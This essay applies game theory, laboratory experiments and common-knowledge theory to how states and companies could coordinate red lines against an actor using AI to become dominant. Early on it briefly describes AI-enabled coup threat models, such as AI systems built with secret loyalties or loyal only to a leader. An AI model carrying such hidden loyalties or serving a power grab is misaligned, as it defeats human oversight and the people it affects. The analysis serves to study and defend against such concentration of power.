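# Predeclared red lines and public tripwires for coordinating resistance to a dominant AI actor

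## The coordination problem that red lines are meant to solve

A red line is a publicly declared limit, with a warning that crossing it will bring a response. Diplomats have long drawn red lines around territory and weapons. Governments, companies and campaigners now draw them for artificial intelligence (AI) as well, mostly around things that no AI system should do. A less common proposal uses them against the concentration of power. It concerns a company, government or group (the aspiring dominant actor) that is using AI to reach a position that all the others together could no longer check. The other companies, states and organisations that have AI (the holders) may together be strong enough to stop it by withholding chips and cloud services, cutting trade or, in the last resort, using force. Even if they all want to stop it, they may do nothing, because a holder that acts alone suffers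 for it without stopping the actor. If the holders agree beforehand on a line, and on a public measurement that shows when the actor has crossed it, each has some reason to think that the others will act too.

### Why AI raises the question

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could let a few people seize a country. This has always taken many people, because soldiers must obey and officials must keep the government running. AI that can do their work removes that need. Leaders could replace their staff with systems loyal only to them. Insiders at an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that an army later deploys. Or a handful of people could keep the strongest capabilities for planning, hacking and weapons design to themselves.

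In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who sees an ordinary military coup as a coordination game. Most officers want to end up on the winning side, so the plotters must convince them that everyone else is already going along. An actor with a loyal AI workforce can largely avoid this problem, but the people who would resist still have to coordinate with each other.

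Speed and secrecy make coordination harder. James Tillman, writing in Forethought's *ForeWord* in November 2026, describes models that keep improving when their owner uses far more computing power on a single task than training tasks typically received. If using 100 or 10,000 times as much is worthwhile, he expects the most impressive capabilities to advance much faster and evaluators to find it much harder to rule out dangerous ones. Outsiders mostly cannot see this, since only the company knows how much computing power its training tasks used. A company could therefore gain a great deal of capability without releasing a new model, or even training one.

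### Ten holders who would all gain

In a simple example, ten holders face one aspiring dominant actor, and resistance succeeds if at least six join. A holder that joins gains 2 if resistance succeeds and loses 3 if it fails, because the actor punishes those who tried. A holder that stays out gets 0. These payoffs measure only how much better or worse a holder fares by joining than by staying out, so the 0 does not mean that domination is harmless.

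Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, give the participants in a coup d'état payoffs of the same form. If P is the chance that resistance succeeds once this holder has joined, joining is worth on average

2P − 3(1 − P) = 5P − 3.

That is at least zero only if P is at least 3/5. In general, the required chance is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, so only their ratio matters. *Observing Actions in Bayesian Games* (2019) uses a version in which an attack has a cost c between 0 and 1, a successful attacker nets 1 − c and a failed one nets −c. Dividing the ten holders' payoffs of 2 and −3 by 5 gives this version with c = 3/5. Protecting those who join can lower the required chance considerably. If the loss fell from 3 to 1, a holder would need only a one-in-three chance of success.

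The ten actors have two stable outcomes. If all of them resist, each gets 2, and one that dropped out would get 0, so nobody drops out. If none resists, each gets 0, and one that resisted alone would lose 3, so nobody starts. Nothing in between is stable, because with one to five joiners, those who joined regret it, and with six to nine, those who stayed out do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or assurance game. *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (Avramopoulos, 2016) uses the standard term "coordination failure" for ending up in the worse of the two stable outcomes.

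All ten holders can know every number in the example and want the actor stopped, yet still fail to act because each lacks confidence that the other nine will join. Suppose each holder thinks that every other holder will join with the same probability, independently of the rest. The third column below gives the average payoff from joining. The last column is for a variant of the game in which bystanders share the gain.

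| Chance that each other holder joins | Chance of success if this holder joins | Value of joining if only joiners gain | Value of joining if everyone gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 27% | −1.67 | −1.87 |
| 50% | 50% | −0.50 | −1.01 |
| 60% | 73% | +0.67 | −0.30 |
| 70% | 90% | +1.51 | +0.05 |
| 80% | 98% | +1.90 | +0.07 |

In the third column, joining becomes worthwhile when a holder puts the others' chance of joining at about 54%. A holder that expects even odds does not join, but one that is slightly more hopeful does. Small shifts in what holders expect of one another therefore decide the outcome, and a public red line is meant to produce such a shift.

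The number of holders needed to stop the actor is not fixed at six either. In both coup models, the outcome depends on the strength of the attack relative to the strength of the regime. A weak enough regime falls regardless of who attacks, one of middling strength falls only if enough people join, and a strong enough one survives even if everybody does. An aspiring dominant actor whose lead is growing moves through these cases in order. When it takes eight of the ten holders to stop it, each must think each of the others is about 75% likely to join before joining makes sense. When it takes all ten, the figure is about 94%. Once even all ten cannot stop it, trust among them no longer helps. If holders wait for better evidence of the actor's intentions while its lead grows, they will need more allies to stop it.

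### When those who stay out also benefit

Stopping a dominant actor would help every remaining actor, including a holder that stayed out of the fight and kept selling to both sides. The assumption so far that only joiners gain from success therefore makes coordination look easier than it would be.

If all ten holders instead gain 2 when resistance succeeds, joining changes a holder's payoff in only two cases. If exactly five others join, its joining makes resistance succeed and it gains 2. If fewer than five others join, it loses 3. If six or more others join, it gains 2 whether or not it joins. So it joins only if the chance that exactly five others join is at least one and a half times the chance that fewer than five do. The tipping point rises to about 68%, as the last column of the table shows. Even above that point, the advantage of joining never exceeds 0.09, so a trivial added burden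 would outweigh it.

If joining costs each holder 1 in lost trade, even when resistance succeeds, "all resist" is no longer stable, because any one of the ten could leave, keep the 2 and save the 1. Exactly six joiners would be stable, since resistance would fail if any of them left. But there are 210 ways to pick six holders out of ten, and every holder would rather be among the four who stay out. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (2013) describes the general pattern. A group that needs every member's contribution faces a stag hunt, while in a group that needs fewer, a mixture of contributors and free riders can persist if the cost of contributing is low enough.

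In 1980 the psychologist Robyn Dawes used the term "social dilemma" for a situation in which each actor does best by defecting, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all cooperated. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies the idea to AI governance and adds that the incentive to defect grows with the number of actors, because each one's restraint has less effect. Actors who understand a social dilemma still have reason to defect, so only enforcement can secure cooperation.

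How much a red line can do depends on which of these games its holders are playing. In a plain stag hunt, they need only a reason to expect each other to join, and an announcement might supply one. In a social dilemma, an announcement changes nothing unless it comes with rewards for joining or penalties for staying out. Real resistance would probably mix the two. Everyone would benefit from preventing a dominant actor's rise, but only the states that helped would gain a say in what came next.

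### Lines, tripwires and the people they address

A red line needs a tripwire, a threshold, a response and an adjudicator. The tripwire is an observable event or measurement, chosen in advance, that shows that an actor has crossed the line or is about to. The threshold is the value at which the tripwire goes off. The response is the joint action that the holders have promised to take when that happens, and the adjudicator decides whether it has happened. For example, the ten holders might declare that no company may control half of the world's AI chips. Their tripwire could be a quarterly count of chips, with a threshold of 40%. An inspectorate could certify the count, and the holders could promise to stop supplying any company above the threshold.

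Most public discussion of AI red lines concerns dangerous uses and behaviours of AI rather than the dominance of one actor. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched in September 2025, defines them as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Its examples include letting AI launch nuclear weapons and allowing systems to replicate themselves without human authorisation. None of its examples forbids a company or state from outgrowing the rest. Experience with such lines is good evidence of how hard it is to define and measure a limit, but much weaker evidence about whether others would unite against a powerful actor.

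People also put lines to three different uses, which are easy to run together because the wording can be identical.

A developer can make promises about its own conduct. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, leading companies pledged to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable, and OpenAI's safety framework says the company will "halt further development" of a model with critical hacking abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. A state could similarly promise not to use AI to dominate others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a State A that is heading for a decisive strategic advantage through AI. To avoid a preventive attack, A wants to convince State B, before gaining the advantage, that it will not use it against B's sovereignty. A can try to do this by, for example, tying its own hands or spending resources it cannot recover.

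A state can also use a red line to threaten a rival. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that major powers would sabotage any rival's project that was about to secure a monopoly on superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers critics of the idea and maintains that no superpower would allow a rival to turn an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. That may be true of superpowers, but a state that can wreck the project by itself does not need five partners, so it hardly faces the ten holders' problem.

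For the ten holders, a red line serves as a signal to one another. Its political precedent is the constitutional limit. Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) treats the policing of citizens' rights as a coordination problem: officials respect the limits on their power when it is in their interest, and citizens who differ from one another find it hard to agree unaided on when to act. An aspiring dominant actor may also read the holders' line, and it may hold back if it believes it. But the line must first lead the holders themselves to expect a joint response, because otherwise the actor has no reason to fear one.

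### What a working tripwire needs

The closest thing to a theory of such a signal comes from the study of law. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) models a seller who may cheat two buyers. Only a boycott by both buyers deters the seller, so neither will boycott without expecting the other to. The buyers also have different private views of what counts as cheating. To coordinate, they need a public institution that classifies conduct as a breach or not, and each must know that the other consults it. Applied to AI, the model suggests that a tripwire requires agreement, observation, a threshold that is hard to evade, an adjudicator and a credible response.

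Agreement has to include every holder whose help is indispensable. If a plan needs six of ten holders, it can survive four refusals but not five. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, buyers will accept the losses from a boycott only if the common classification covers the things they personally care about often enough. What the participating holders agree on serves as a focal point, the option people pick when they must match each other's choices, because they expect everyone to notice it.

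Observation has to be public as well as accurate, because the holders need common knowledge of the crossing, meaning that everyone knows of it, knows that everyone knows, and so on. Accurate observation is difficult even when it doesn't have to be public. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a critique of the sabotage proposal, points out that a stockpile of chips may be meant for an ordinary national cloud service, while an advance in algorithms may not show up in chip counts. Its example of such an advance is R1, the model with which the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Misreading the stockpile leads to an attack on a harmless project, and missing the advance leads to no response.

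The threshold must be precise enough to test, and staying just below it must mean giving up a real advantage. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends marking out what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly not, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case. This is sound advice, but an actor with something to gain will operate in whatever grey area remains. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), 76 experts from 16 countries encountered a related difficulty at a closed session in London in December 2025. AI already helps to improve AI, and because the process is continuous, any limit on it looks arbitrary and invites dispute. The experts were discussing safety, not defence against domination, but a limit on one actor's lead would meet the same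 objection.

Someone must then decide whether the actor has crossed the line. Hadfield and Weingast call this role the authoritative steward, a person or body everyone recognises as having the last word on unclear cases, as the Law Speaker had in medieval Iceland. The steward has to be neutral because each buyer must predict its rulings and expect the other buyer to predict the same ones. They conclude that such a system tolerates much less noise than it would if each buyer's own prediction were all that mattered. An adjudicator that delays its ruling for a month could do as much damage to the ten holders as one that takes a bribe.

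The last requirement is a response that the holders will carry out. A promise made years earlier does not change the payoffs when the tripwire goes off. A holder still gains 2 if resistance succeeds and loses 3 if it fails, so it will keep its promise only if it thinks the chance of success is at least 3/5.

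## How an agreed line lets separate actors resist at the same moment

### Matching choices without talking

A line can make a holder more confident that the others will act, even though it changes nobody's payoffs. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people how they would meet someone in New York on a certain day without agreeing on a place or time or being able to communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon is no better for a meeting than two o'clock, but people pick it because they expect the other person to think of it and to expect the same of them.

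Holders watching an aspiring dominant actor pull ahead know whom to resist, but not when. If its lead grows by a few percent a month, no single month looks like the moment to act. One holder might privately lose patience in March and another in September, and each would then resist alone. A published line lets them all act at the same time, when the actor crosses it.

A complete ban is easier to coordinate around than a limit on a matter of degree because, unlike a ban, a limit has nearby alternatives that would serve just as well. Schelling argued that countries at war can keep to a rule of "no gas" without discussing it, whereas "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and against whom. Similarly, someone who proposes to act when the dominant actor controls 40% of the world's AI chips has to explain why not 38% or 45%, and a party that would rather wait can always suggest a slightly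 higher number.

An agreement can partly make up for this, because naming a number makes it stand out. *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* reports two experiments in which legal rules created focal points. In one, people negotiating a contract coordinated around the default rule.

But several prominent candidates can spoil the effect. *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2024) describes an experiment in which students were offered $5 for picking the same item as an unseen partner. When the options were two obscure American presidents, James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce, and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64% picked Tianjin, the odd one out. When they were Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai, only 38% picked the city, and two randomly chosen students would have matched about a third of the time, no better than chance. The famous names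 had distracted students from the odd one out, since 92% of those told to look for it chose Shanghai. Limits on compute, capabilities and market share are all plausible red lines for AI, so actors who each have a different one in mind may all be ready to resist, but at different times.

### A ruler, two groups and a bribe

Nobody in Schelling's New York is trying to keep the two people apart. Weingast's 1997 model includes a ruler who would like to. The ruler can respect the rights of two groups of citizens, A and B, take from both, or take from one and give the other a share. The groups then decide at the same time whether to resist, and the ruler fails only if both do. Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, turned the model into a laboratory game with these payoffs:

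| What happens | Ruler | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler takes nothing, nobody resists | 6 | 8 | 8 | 22 |
| Ruler takes from both, nobody resists | 12 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Ruler takes from A and pays B, nobody resists | 8 | 2 | 9 | 19 |
| Both groups resist | 0 | 7 | 7 | 14 |

When the ruler takes from a group, the group loses 6 and the ruler gains only 3, because the seizure destroys the rest. A ruler who favours group B gives it 1 of those 3. A group that resists loses 1 whether or not the resistance works.

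If the ruler takes from both groups, they are in a stag hunt. A group that gives in gets 2, while one that resists gets 7 if the other joins and 1 if it does not. Resisting is therefore the better choice if a group thinks the chance that the other will join is above one in six, and an announcement might easily raise its estimate above that level.

Divide-and-conquer is much harder to defeat. When the ruler takes from A and pays B, B gets 9 by standing aside and 7 by helping to defeat the ruler, so it stands aside whatever A does. A expects this and gives in, since resisting alone would leave it with 1 instead of 2. If they play only once, there are three stable outcomes: the ruler takes from both because each group expects the other to give in, takes from A alone, or takes from B alone. The outcome with the highest total payoff, in which the ruler takes nothing, is not stable. B could promise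 to help A, but it would have no reason to keep the promise.

Weingast's way out is repetition. Suppose that the game goes on indefinitely and that each group resists every transgression, whoever the victim is, for as long as the other has always done the same. If either group ever stands aside, the other never helps it again, and the ruler takes from both in every later round. B must then choose between 9 today followed by 2 in each later round, and 7 today followed by 8 in each later round. If each round counts δ times as much as the one before, resisting is better when

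7 + 8δ/(1 − δ) > 9 + 2δ/(1 − δ),

which holds for any δ above 1/4. A ruler who expects this leaves both groups alone.

The repeated game also has stable outcomes in which the ruler takes from A in every round while B collects its share, and no one can gain by changing course alone. Patience makes joint resistance possible, but the groups still have to coordinate on it. A constitution, as a pact between groups with different interests, can help by specifying which acts against one group call for resistance by the other. Without such a pact, B can treat A's loss as none of its concern, but under one it knows that A will count standing aside as a breach and withhold its help later.

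If each country drew a red line only around its own supplies, country B would have no reason to act when an aspiring dominant actor cut off country A. The actor could also offer B early access to its best models, cheap compute, or an exemption from whatever it imposed on the others.

The threat to withhold help only works if help will still matter later. Once an actor is dominant, A can no longer rescue B, so B has less to fear from A's resentment. But B also has less reason to trust the actor. Myerson's (2008) *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* treats leaders' temptation to deny costly debts to past supporters as a central problem of politics. Suppose that δ is 0.9 and that B believes the actor, once dominant, would keep paying it with probability r and would otherwise take from it in every round. If joint resistance would end the threat for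 good, B does better by resisting with A whenever r is below about 0.83. So B should refuse the bribe even if it fairly trusts the actor, provided it expects A to resist too. Myerson's remedy is a forum in which supporters can judge the leader's conduct together, but an actor whose staff and soldiers were mostly AI systems would have little need to grant one.

An agreed line can also help people inside the dominant actor coordinate. *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn, 2013) studies administrators whom a government asks to carry out rights violations. If the legal limits are common knowledge, they can shape how each administrator expects colleagues to respond to such an order. Engineers and officials could likewise use a red line to judge whether their colleagues would refuse an order, as long as the actor still depends on them.

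### What a shared classification needs

In the laboratory version of the game, both groups can see that the ruler has transgressed. Real holders will often disagree about whether a transgression has occurred, as the two buyers do in Hadfield and Weingast's model of a boycott. Hadfield and Weingast derive the properties that a shared classification must have from what a buyer needs to believe before it will accept the losses from boycotting.

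The two buyers have to reach the same verdict, so the rules must be clear and not contradict each other. The boycott costs money now and brings benefits only through better behaviour later, so the rules must also be stable. Nobody can list every future case, so buyers must be able to apply published principles and past rulings to new ones. Each buyer also knows things about its own circumstances that nobody else does, so it needs a chance to present evidence and arguments. The adjudicator has to give its reasons publicly so that the other buyer can learn from them too.

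Here such properties are practical conditions for getting two wary parties to act together, though lawyers and philosophers often present them as moral virtues of a legal system. They don't depend on a central enforcer. Hadfield and Weingast cite gold-rush California before it had a state government, and the merchants of medieval Europe, as examples of legal order without one. This is encouraging for holders of AI, who have no world government to call on.

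It also qualifies Schelling's preference for blunt limits. His warring countries had no court, so their limit had to be obvious to both sides. Holders with a trusted adjudicator could use a more complicated line, such as one that counts rented chips but exempts weather forecasting. Without an adjudicator, they would be safer with a cruder line that everyone reads the same way.

### Resistance in the laboratory

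In Cason and Mui's experiment, 522 students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia played the two-group game for real money. Each group of three had one ruler and two responders. The instructions used neutral wording, so the ruler chose an "earnings square" and the responders chose X or Y. In half of the set-ups, after seeing the ruler's decision, each responder could send the other a non-binding message saying which they intended to choose. The ruler knew about the messages but could not read them.

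Rulers soon learned not to take from both responders. Nearly half of all attempts to take from both came in the first ten rounds, when joint resistance defeated 69% of them. After that, 95.5% of transgressions were divide-and-conquer. The table leaves out the first 20 rounds.

| Who plays whom | Ruler transgresses, no messages | Ruler transgresses, messages | Both resist divide-and-conquer, no messages | Both resist divide-and-conquer, messages |
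|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners every round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Same partners for 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |
| Same partners for 8 rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Same partners, one-in-eight chance of ending after each round | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |

Messages reduced transgression in every row, although the fall in the eight-round games was only marginally significant. Repetition without messages worked less well than Weingast's argument might suggest. Even with both messages and repetition, the best case, rulers transgressed 44% of the time.

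The useful messages came from the player whom the ruler had paid. When only the victim signalled an intention to resist, both players resisted in 25 of 1,107 cases, about 2%. When both players signalled it, both resisted in 337 of 571 cases, or 59%. Everyone expects the victim to want resistance, so its message adds little information. This suggests that the most valuable signatory to a red line is the holder that the dominant actor would most like to buy off.

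Repeated play also lets the ruler punish resistance. In nine of the eight-round games where the ruler transgressed in at least six rounds, only the favoured player resisted in the first round. In eight of those nine games, the ruler made that player the next victim. When Cason and Mui reshuffled the responders' labels every round, so that the ruler could not tell who had resisted before, joint resistance in eight-round games without messages rose from 8.4% to 24.8%, a larger increase than messages had produced.

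In *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, Cason and Mui (2007) found that messages between responders raised the share of rounds without transgression from 7% to between 25% and 37%, depending on whether the responders talked before or after the ruler's decision. But when the rulers could read the messages, they used them to choose their targets. A public list of signatories would help an aspiring dominant actor in the same way, which is awkward for a device that is meant to be public. The parties to the line could publish it and keep their individual promises confidential, but each would then know less about what the others had promised.

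In *Rich communication, social motivations, and coordinated resistance against divide-and-conquer*, Cason and Mui (2015) let responders write freely instead of sending restricted messages, and successful joint resistance rose from 15% to 58%. The results also seem to carry over from individuals to teams. When Cason and Mui made every player in the repeated game a group, responders resisted and rulers transgressed at the same rates as when the players were individuals. This makes the experiments somewhat more relevant to states and companies, but the players were still students competing for modest sums, everybody knew the payoffs, and the ruler never grew too strong to stop.

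### When a line suits some holders better than others

B has a reason to prefer no resistance at all. Holders who all want to resist can still disagree over which line to set. A country with many chips and mediocre models would prefer a limit on capabilities, while a country with excellent models and few chips would prefer a limit on compute.

Schelling was fairly optimistic about such cases. In his informal trials, most people in both roles still chose heads over tails when heads paid one of them more. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) gives less reason for optimism. Participants chose between labelled options and were rewarded for matching. When both options paid both players equally, most pairs matched on the obvious one. When each option paid a different player very slightly more, the labels lost much of their effect and mismatches became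 common. In one version (instructions in the web appendix), participants only had to imagine being paired with a University of Chicago student.

One explanation that Crawford and colleagues consider is level-k thinking, in which people start from an instinctive choice and reason only a few steps beyond it. If each player chooses the option that pays them more, they fail to match. They also fail if each goes one step further and defers to the other's preference. They match only when one reasons further than the other. With equal payoffs, neither player has a preference for the other to defer to, so both choose the option with the obvious label.

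*Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* found that larger rewards improved coordination only when the payoffs were symmetric. In asymmetric games, coordination stayed close to the rate predicted by an equilibrium in which players randomise. With two options, one paying the players a and b and the other paying them b and a, that rate is 2ab/(a + b)², which is at most one half.

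Players in these games cannot talk to each other, but holders can negotiate. If they agree on one line beforehand, nobody has to guess which line the others have in mind. Their payoffs still differ, so some will risk more than others to defend it. For example, if the line protects one of the ten holders so poorly that success is worth only 1 to it instead of 2, that holder needs a 3/4 chance of success before joining, up from 3/5.

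A member has the most influence over where the line is drawn when the others cannot do without it. The only maker of an indispensable chipmaking machine could reasonably demand a line that suits it, while one of several similar cloud providers could not. A group that can do without any one member is therefore freer to choose a sharp, simple line than one that needs everybody.

### From a possible line to a chosen one

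The theory shows that joint resistance can be stable once everybody expects it, but giving in is stable too, so the theory doesn't predict that people will come to expect resistance. Cason and Mui's six 50-round sessions with fixed partners and messages all had the same rules and payoffs, but rulers transgressed in 10% of the later rounds in one session and 94% in another.

Schelling's travellers could settle on Grand Central Station as a meeting place because it was already famous. Holders of AI have no line that is already well known, so someone would have to propose one, and those benefiting from the dominant actor's rise would have good reason to prefer a different line or none. Hadfield and Weingast concede that they do not yet know how to build legal order where none exists.

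## How a public tripwire creates common knowledge, and how uncertainty weakens it

### Knowing what the others know

Holders that have agreed on a red line still need to know when the actor crosses it, and each must be confident that the others know too. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) illustrates the difference with an apartment building where several residents, looking through cracks in their drapes, see an act of vandalism in the courtyard. Each resident knows about the vandalism but doesn't know that anyone else does, so a resident who goes down to stop it has no reason to expect others to join. If they had all been standing in the courtyard, they would have had common knowledge of the vandalism, because each would have seen the others watching.

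Governments that spy on an aspiring dominant actor can each know what it is doing without knowing that the others know. Ten intelligence services might each discover that a company has been buying AI chips through front companies, and each might keep the discovery secret. If an official count of the company's chips were then published, the ten governments would learn nothing new about the company, but each would learn that the other nine know.

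The political scientist Michael Chwe's *Rational Ritual* (2001) uses common knowledge to explain customs that look unrelated, from political ceremonies to the circular layout of festivals in the French Revolution. In a circle, people can see one another watching. The book also uses common knowledge to explain why Internet companies, financial firms and brewers dominate Super Bowl advertising. Everyone who sees such an advertisement knows that a huge audience is seeing it too.

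On the podcast Social Science Bites, the psychologist Steven Pinker explains that autocrats fear common knowledge of their failings because "no regime has the firepower to intimidate every last citizen". An aspiring dominant actor has a similar reason to prevent common knowledge. It can tolerate every holder suspecting the truth as long as none of them can count on the others suspecting it too.

### The electronic mail game

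Private messages can be a poor substitute when publicity is awkward, as the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 with an example called the electronic mail game. In a version of it, two holders, A and B, can stop the actor only by resisting together. They have the same payoffs as the ten holders: each gets 2 if both resist, −3 if it resists alone and 0 if it stays out. A holder also gets −3 if it resists an actor that has not crossed the line.

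Only A can see whether the actor has crossed the red line. If it has, A's computer automatically sends B a message, B's computer confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. The chance of a crossing is 49%, as in the worked version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*.

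- Suppose B has received nothing. Either there was no crossing or A's message vanished. It is about 99% likely that there was no crossing, so B stays out.
- Suppose A has seen the crossing and sent its message, but has received no confirmation. Either the message vanished or B's confirmation did. A lost message is slightly more likely, because B can only confirm a message that arrived. A therefore puts the chance that B knows at just under 50%. It needs a 60% chance that B will join, so it stays out.
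- Suppose B has confirmed the message and heard nothing more. It is slightly more likely than not that the confirmation vanished. In that case A is still waiting for it and will stay out, so B stays out too.

The same argument rules out resistance after the next confirmation and every one after that. A crossing sets off a hundred messages on average, so both holders are usually certain it happened, but neither ever acts.

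The early steps of this reasoning are realistic, although nobody works through a hundred of them and real allies would phone each other. A government that warns an ally and hears nothing back has good reason to hesitate. The result also depends on the payoffs. If protection meant that A lost 1 instead of 3 when resistance failed, A would need only a one-in-three chance that B would act. A could then act on a single unconfirmed message, provided that B acts on receiving it. Protecting those who join can therefore make up for some missing common knowledge.

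Adding more holders does not by itself solve the problem. *Faulty Communication*, a follow-up to Rubinstein's paper, extends his conclusion to groups of more than two who meet publicly but never all together. A series of regional summits could inform every holder but leave each unsure what the others heard at the meetings it missed.

### When each holder has its own estimate

Even without lost messages, holders will differ slightly in their estimates of the actor's strength. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) surveys a theory of the effects of such differences. In its opening example, two people decide whether to invest. Investing pays θ if the other person also invests and θ − 1 if not, and staying out pays 0. If both know that θ is 0.4, there are two stable outcomes: both invest, or neither does. If each instead sees θ with a small random error, the only stable outcome is for each to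 invest when their own reading is above 1/2. At 0.4 neither invests, although both would gain if both did. This holds however small the error is.

The same reasoning applies to resistance. Suppose there are many holders, and a is the share of them that must join for resistance to succeed. Each holder has a slightly inaccurate estimate of a.

1. As before, joining is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least c, the loss from failure divided by the sum of the loss and the gain.
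2. A lower estimate of a means a weaker actor, so holders join if their estimate is below some cutoff.
3. A holder whose estimate lies exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent, so it must put the chance of success at exactly c.
4. The others that join are those with lower estimates. The holder at the cutoff cannot tell whether its own estimate is among the lowest or the highest, so the share that joins is, as far as it knows, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%.
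5. The chance that this share reaches a is therefore 1 − a. Setting 1 − a equal to c puts the cutoff at a = 1 − c.

With a gain of 2 and a loss of 3, c is 0.6, so holders resist only if 40% of them are enough to succeed. If it takes 60%, nobody resists, even though all would gain if everyone did. *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2001) gives the same condition for traders attacking a currency as (1 − a)R = T, where T is the cost of attacking and R is what a successful attack brings in. For the holders, T is 3 and R is 5, so a is 0.4.

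A holder stays out if it estimates that even all the holders together would fail. One with a slightly better estimate expects about half of the others to be more pessimistic and stay out, so it stays out too. The same reasoning then keeps out the next holder, and so on, until the required share is down to 40%. At the other end, holders who believe a handful of them could defeat the actor will join regardless of what the others do. This gives slightly less optimistic holders reason to join, and so on, until the required share is up to the same 40%.

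If there are exactly ten holders, the one at the cutoff considers every number of others joining, from zero to nine, equally likely. The table shows the consequences.

| Holders it takes to stop the actor | Chance of success for the holder at the cutoff | Joins if failure costs 3 | Joins if failure costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70% | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 60% | Indifferent | Yes |
| 6 | 50% | No | Yes |
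| 7 | 40% | No | Yes |
| 8 | 30% | No | No |

An actor with a growing lead therefore becomes safe from resistance well before it becomes too strong to stop. If the loss is 3, the actor is safe once it takes six of the ten holders to defeat it, even though all ten together could still stop it.

### What a public reading changes

If all ten holders see and believe the same public reading, none of them has to guess whether the others have a gloomier estimate. Resistance by all ten is then a stable outcome if success takes six holders, and it stays stable until even ten are not enough. No one resisting is also stable, so the holders need a line declared beforehand as a focal point for joint resistance.

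The effect depends on how precise the public reading is compared with what holders learn privately. Heinemann and colleagues note that, in theory, there is only one outcome if private information is precise enough relative to public information. If each government has excellent spies and the published chip count is crude, the governments may rely on their own intelligence and return to the cautious cutoff. A tripwire therefore has to be good enough for holders to rely on it instead of their own sources, which requires more than being roughly right.

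Public news can matter even if everybody already knew its content. Morris and Shin point out that financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers state the obvious. They argue that this can be entirely rational, since each trader learns from the announcement what other traders are likely to believe. Similarly, a tripwire reading that only confirmed what every government suspected could still lead them all to act.

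Fehr and Heinemann report a laboratory experiment in which players coordinated on random signals, unrelated to the payoffs, when the signals were public and easy to notice. This is worrying, because a false alarm could bring the holders together as readily as a true one. However, Heinemann notes in *Sunspots in Global Games* that irrelevant signals can steer behaviour only in games that would have several stable outcomes without them. If private estimates have left the holders with a single cautious outcome, a ceremony or a calendar date should not, in theory, change that outcome.

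### Common knowledge in the laboratory

Four experiments with 1,033 people tested how much common knowledge adds to ordinary knowledge. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker paired participants as a butcher and a baker. Each could work alone for a small, certain profit or try to make hot dogs with their partner for a larger profit, which they earned only if both chose to work together. Some players learned that working together would pay, but not whether their partner knew. Others also learned that their partner knew, and some that their partner knew that they knew. In the last condition, a loudspeaker announced to everyone that working together would pay.

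In the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), Thomas said that about 15% of participants tried to cooperate with private knowledge, 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge. For holders, confidential briefings might achieve roughly the rise from 15% to 50%, and publication might add the rise from 50% to 85%. Real holders would probably do worse, because the butcher and the baker faced no third party trying to split them and had no reason to doubt the loudspeaker.

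De Freitas and colleagues tested whether people use a public event to infer what others know. In one study, participants read about events such as a car crash that two neighbours either saw together or learned of separately. When the neighbours had seen it together, participants were 87.7% certain that one of them knew of the crash, and 72.5% certain of a belief with six layers of "she knows that I know". A second study used cartoons of two security guards and a spilled cup of coffee, and described a belief with 18 layers, too many for anyone to follow. When the guards had watched the spill in plain view of each other, 89.5% of participants judged this belief justified, compared with 17.5% when each guard had seen it unobserved.

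That 17.5% should have been zero. Some people treat private knowledge as if it were public. A government with secret evidence could make the same mistake, assuming that its allies have seen the evidence too, and then act alone.

Common knowledge does not always produce the best coordination. Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2013), in *You Better Play 7*, had pairs play thirteen rounds of a coordination game and gave some of them advice to pick the option that was best for both. The advice helped even when players didn't know whether their partner had it too. Under some conditions, pairs in which each player also knew that the other had the advice coordinated more often than pairs with common knowledge. People evidently don't need an infinite chain of "I know that you know" to coordinate. But Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, argue that knowledge of limited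 depth always leaves groups prone to failure, because one more layer may change who knows what.

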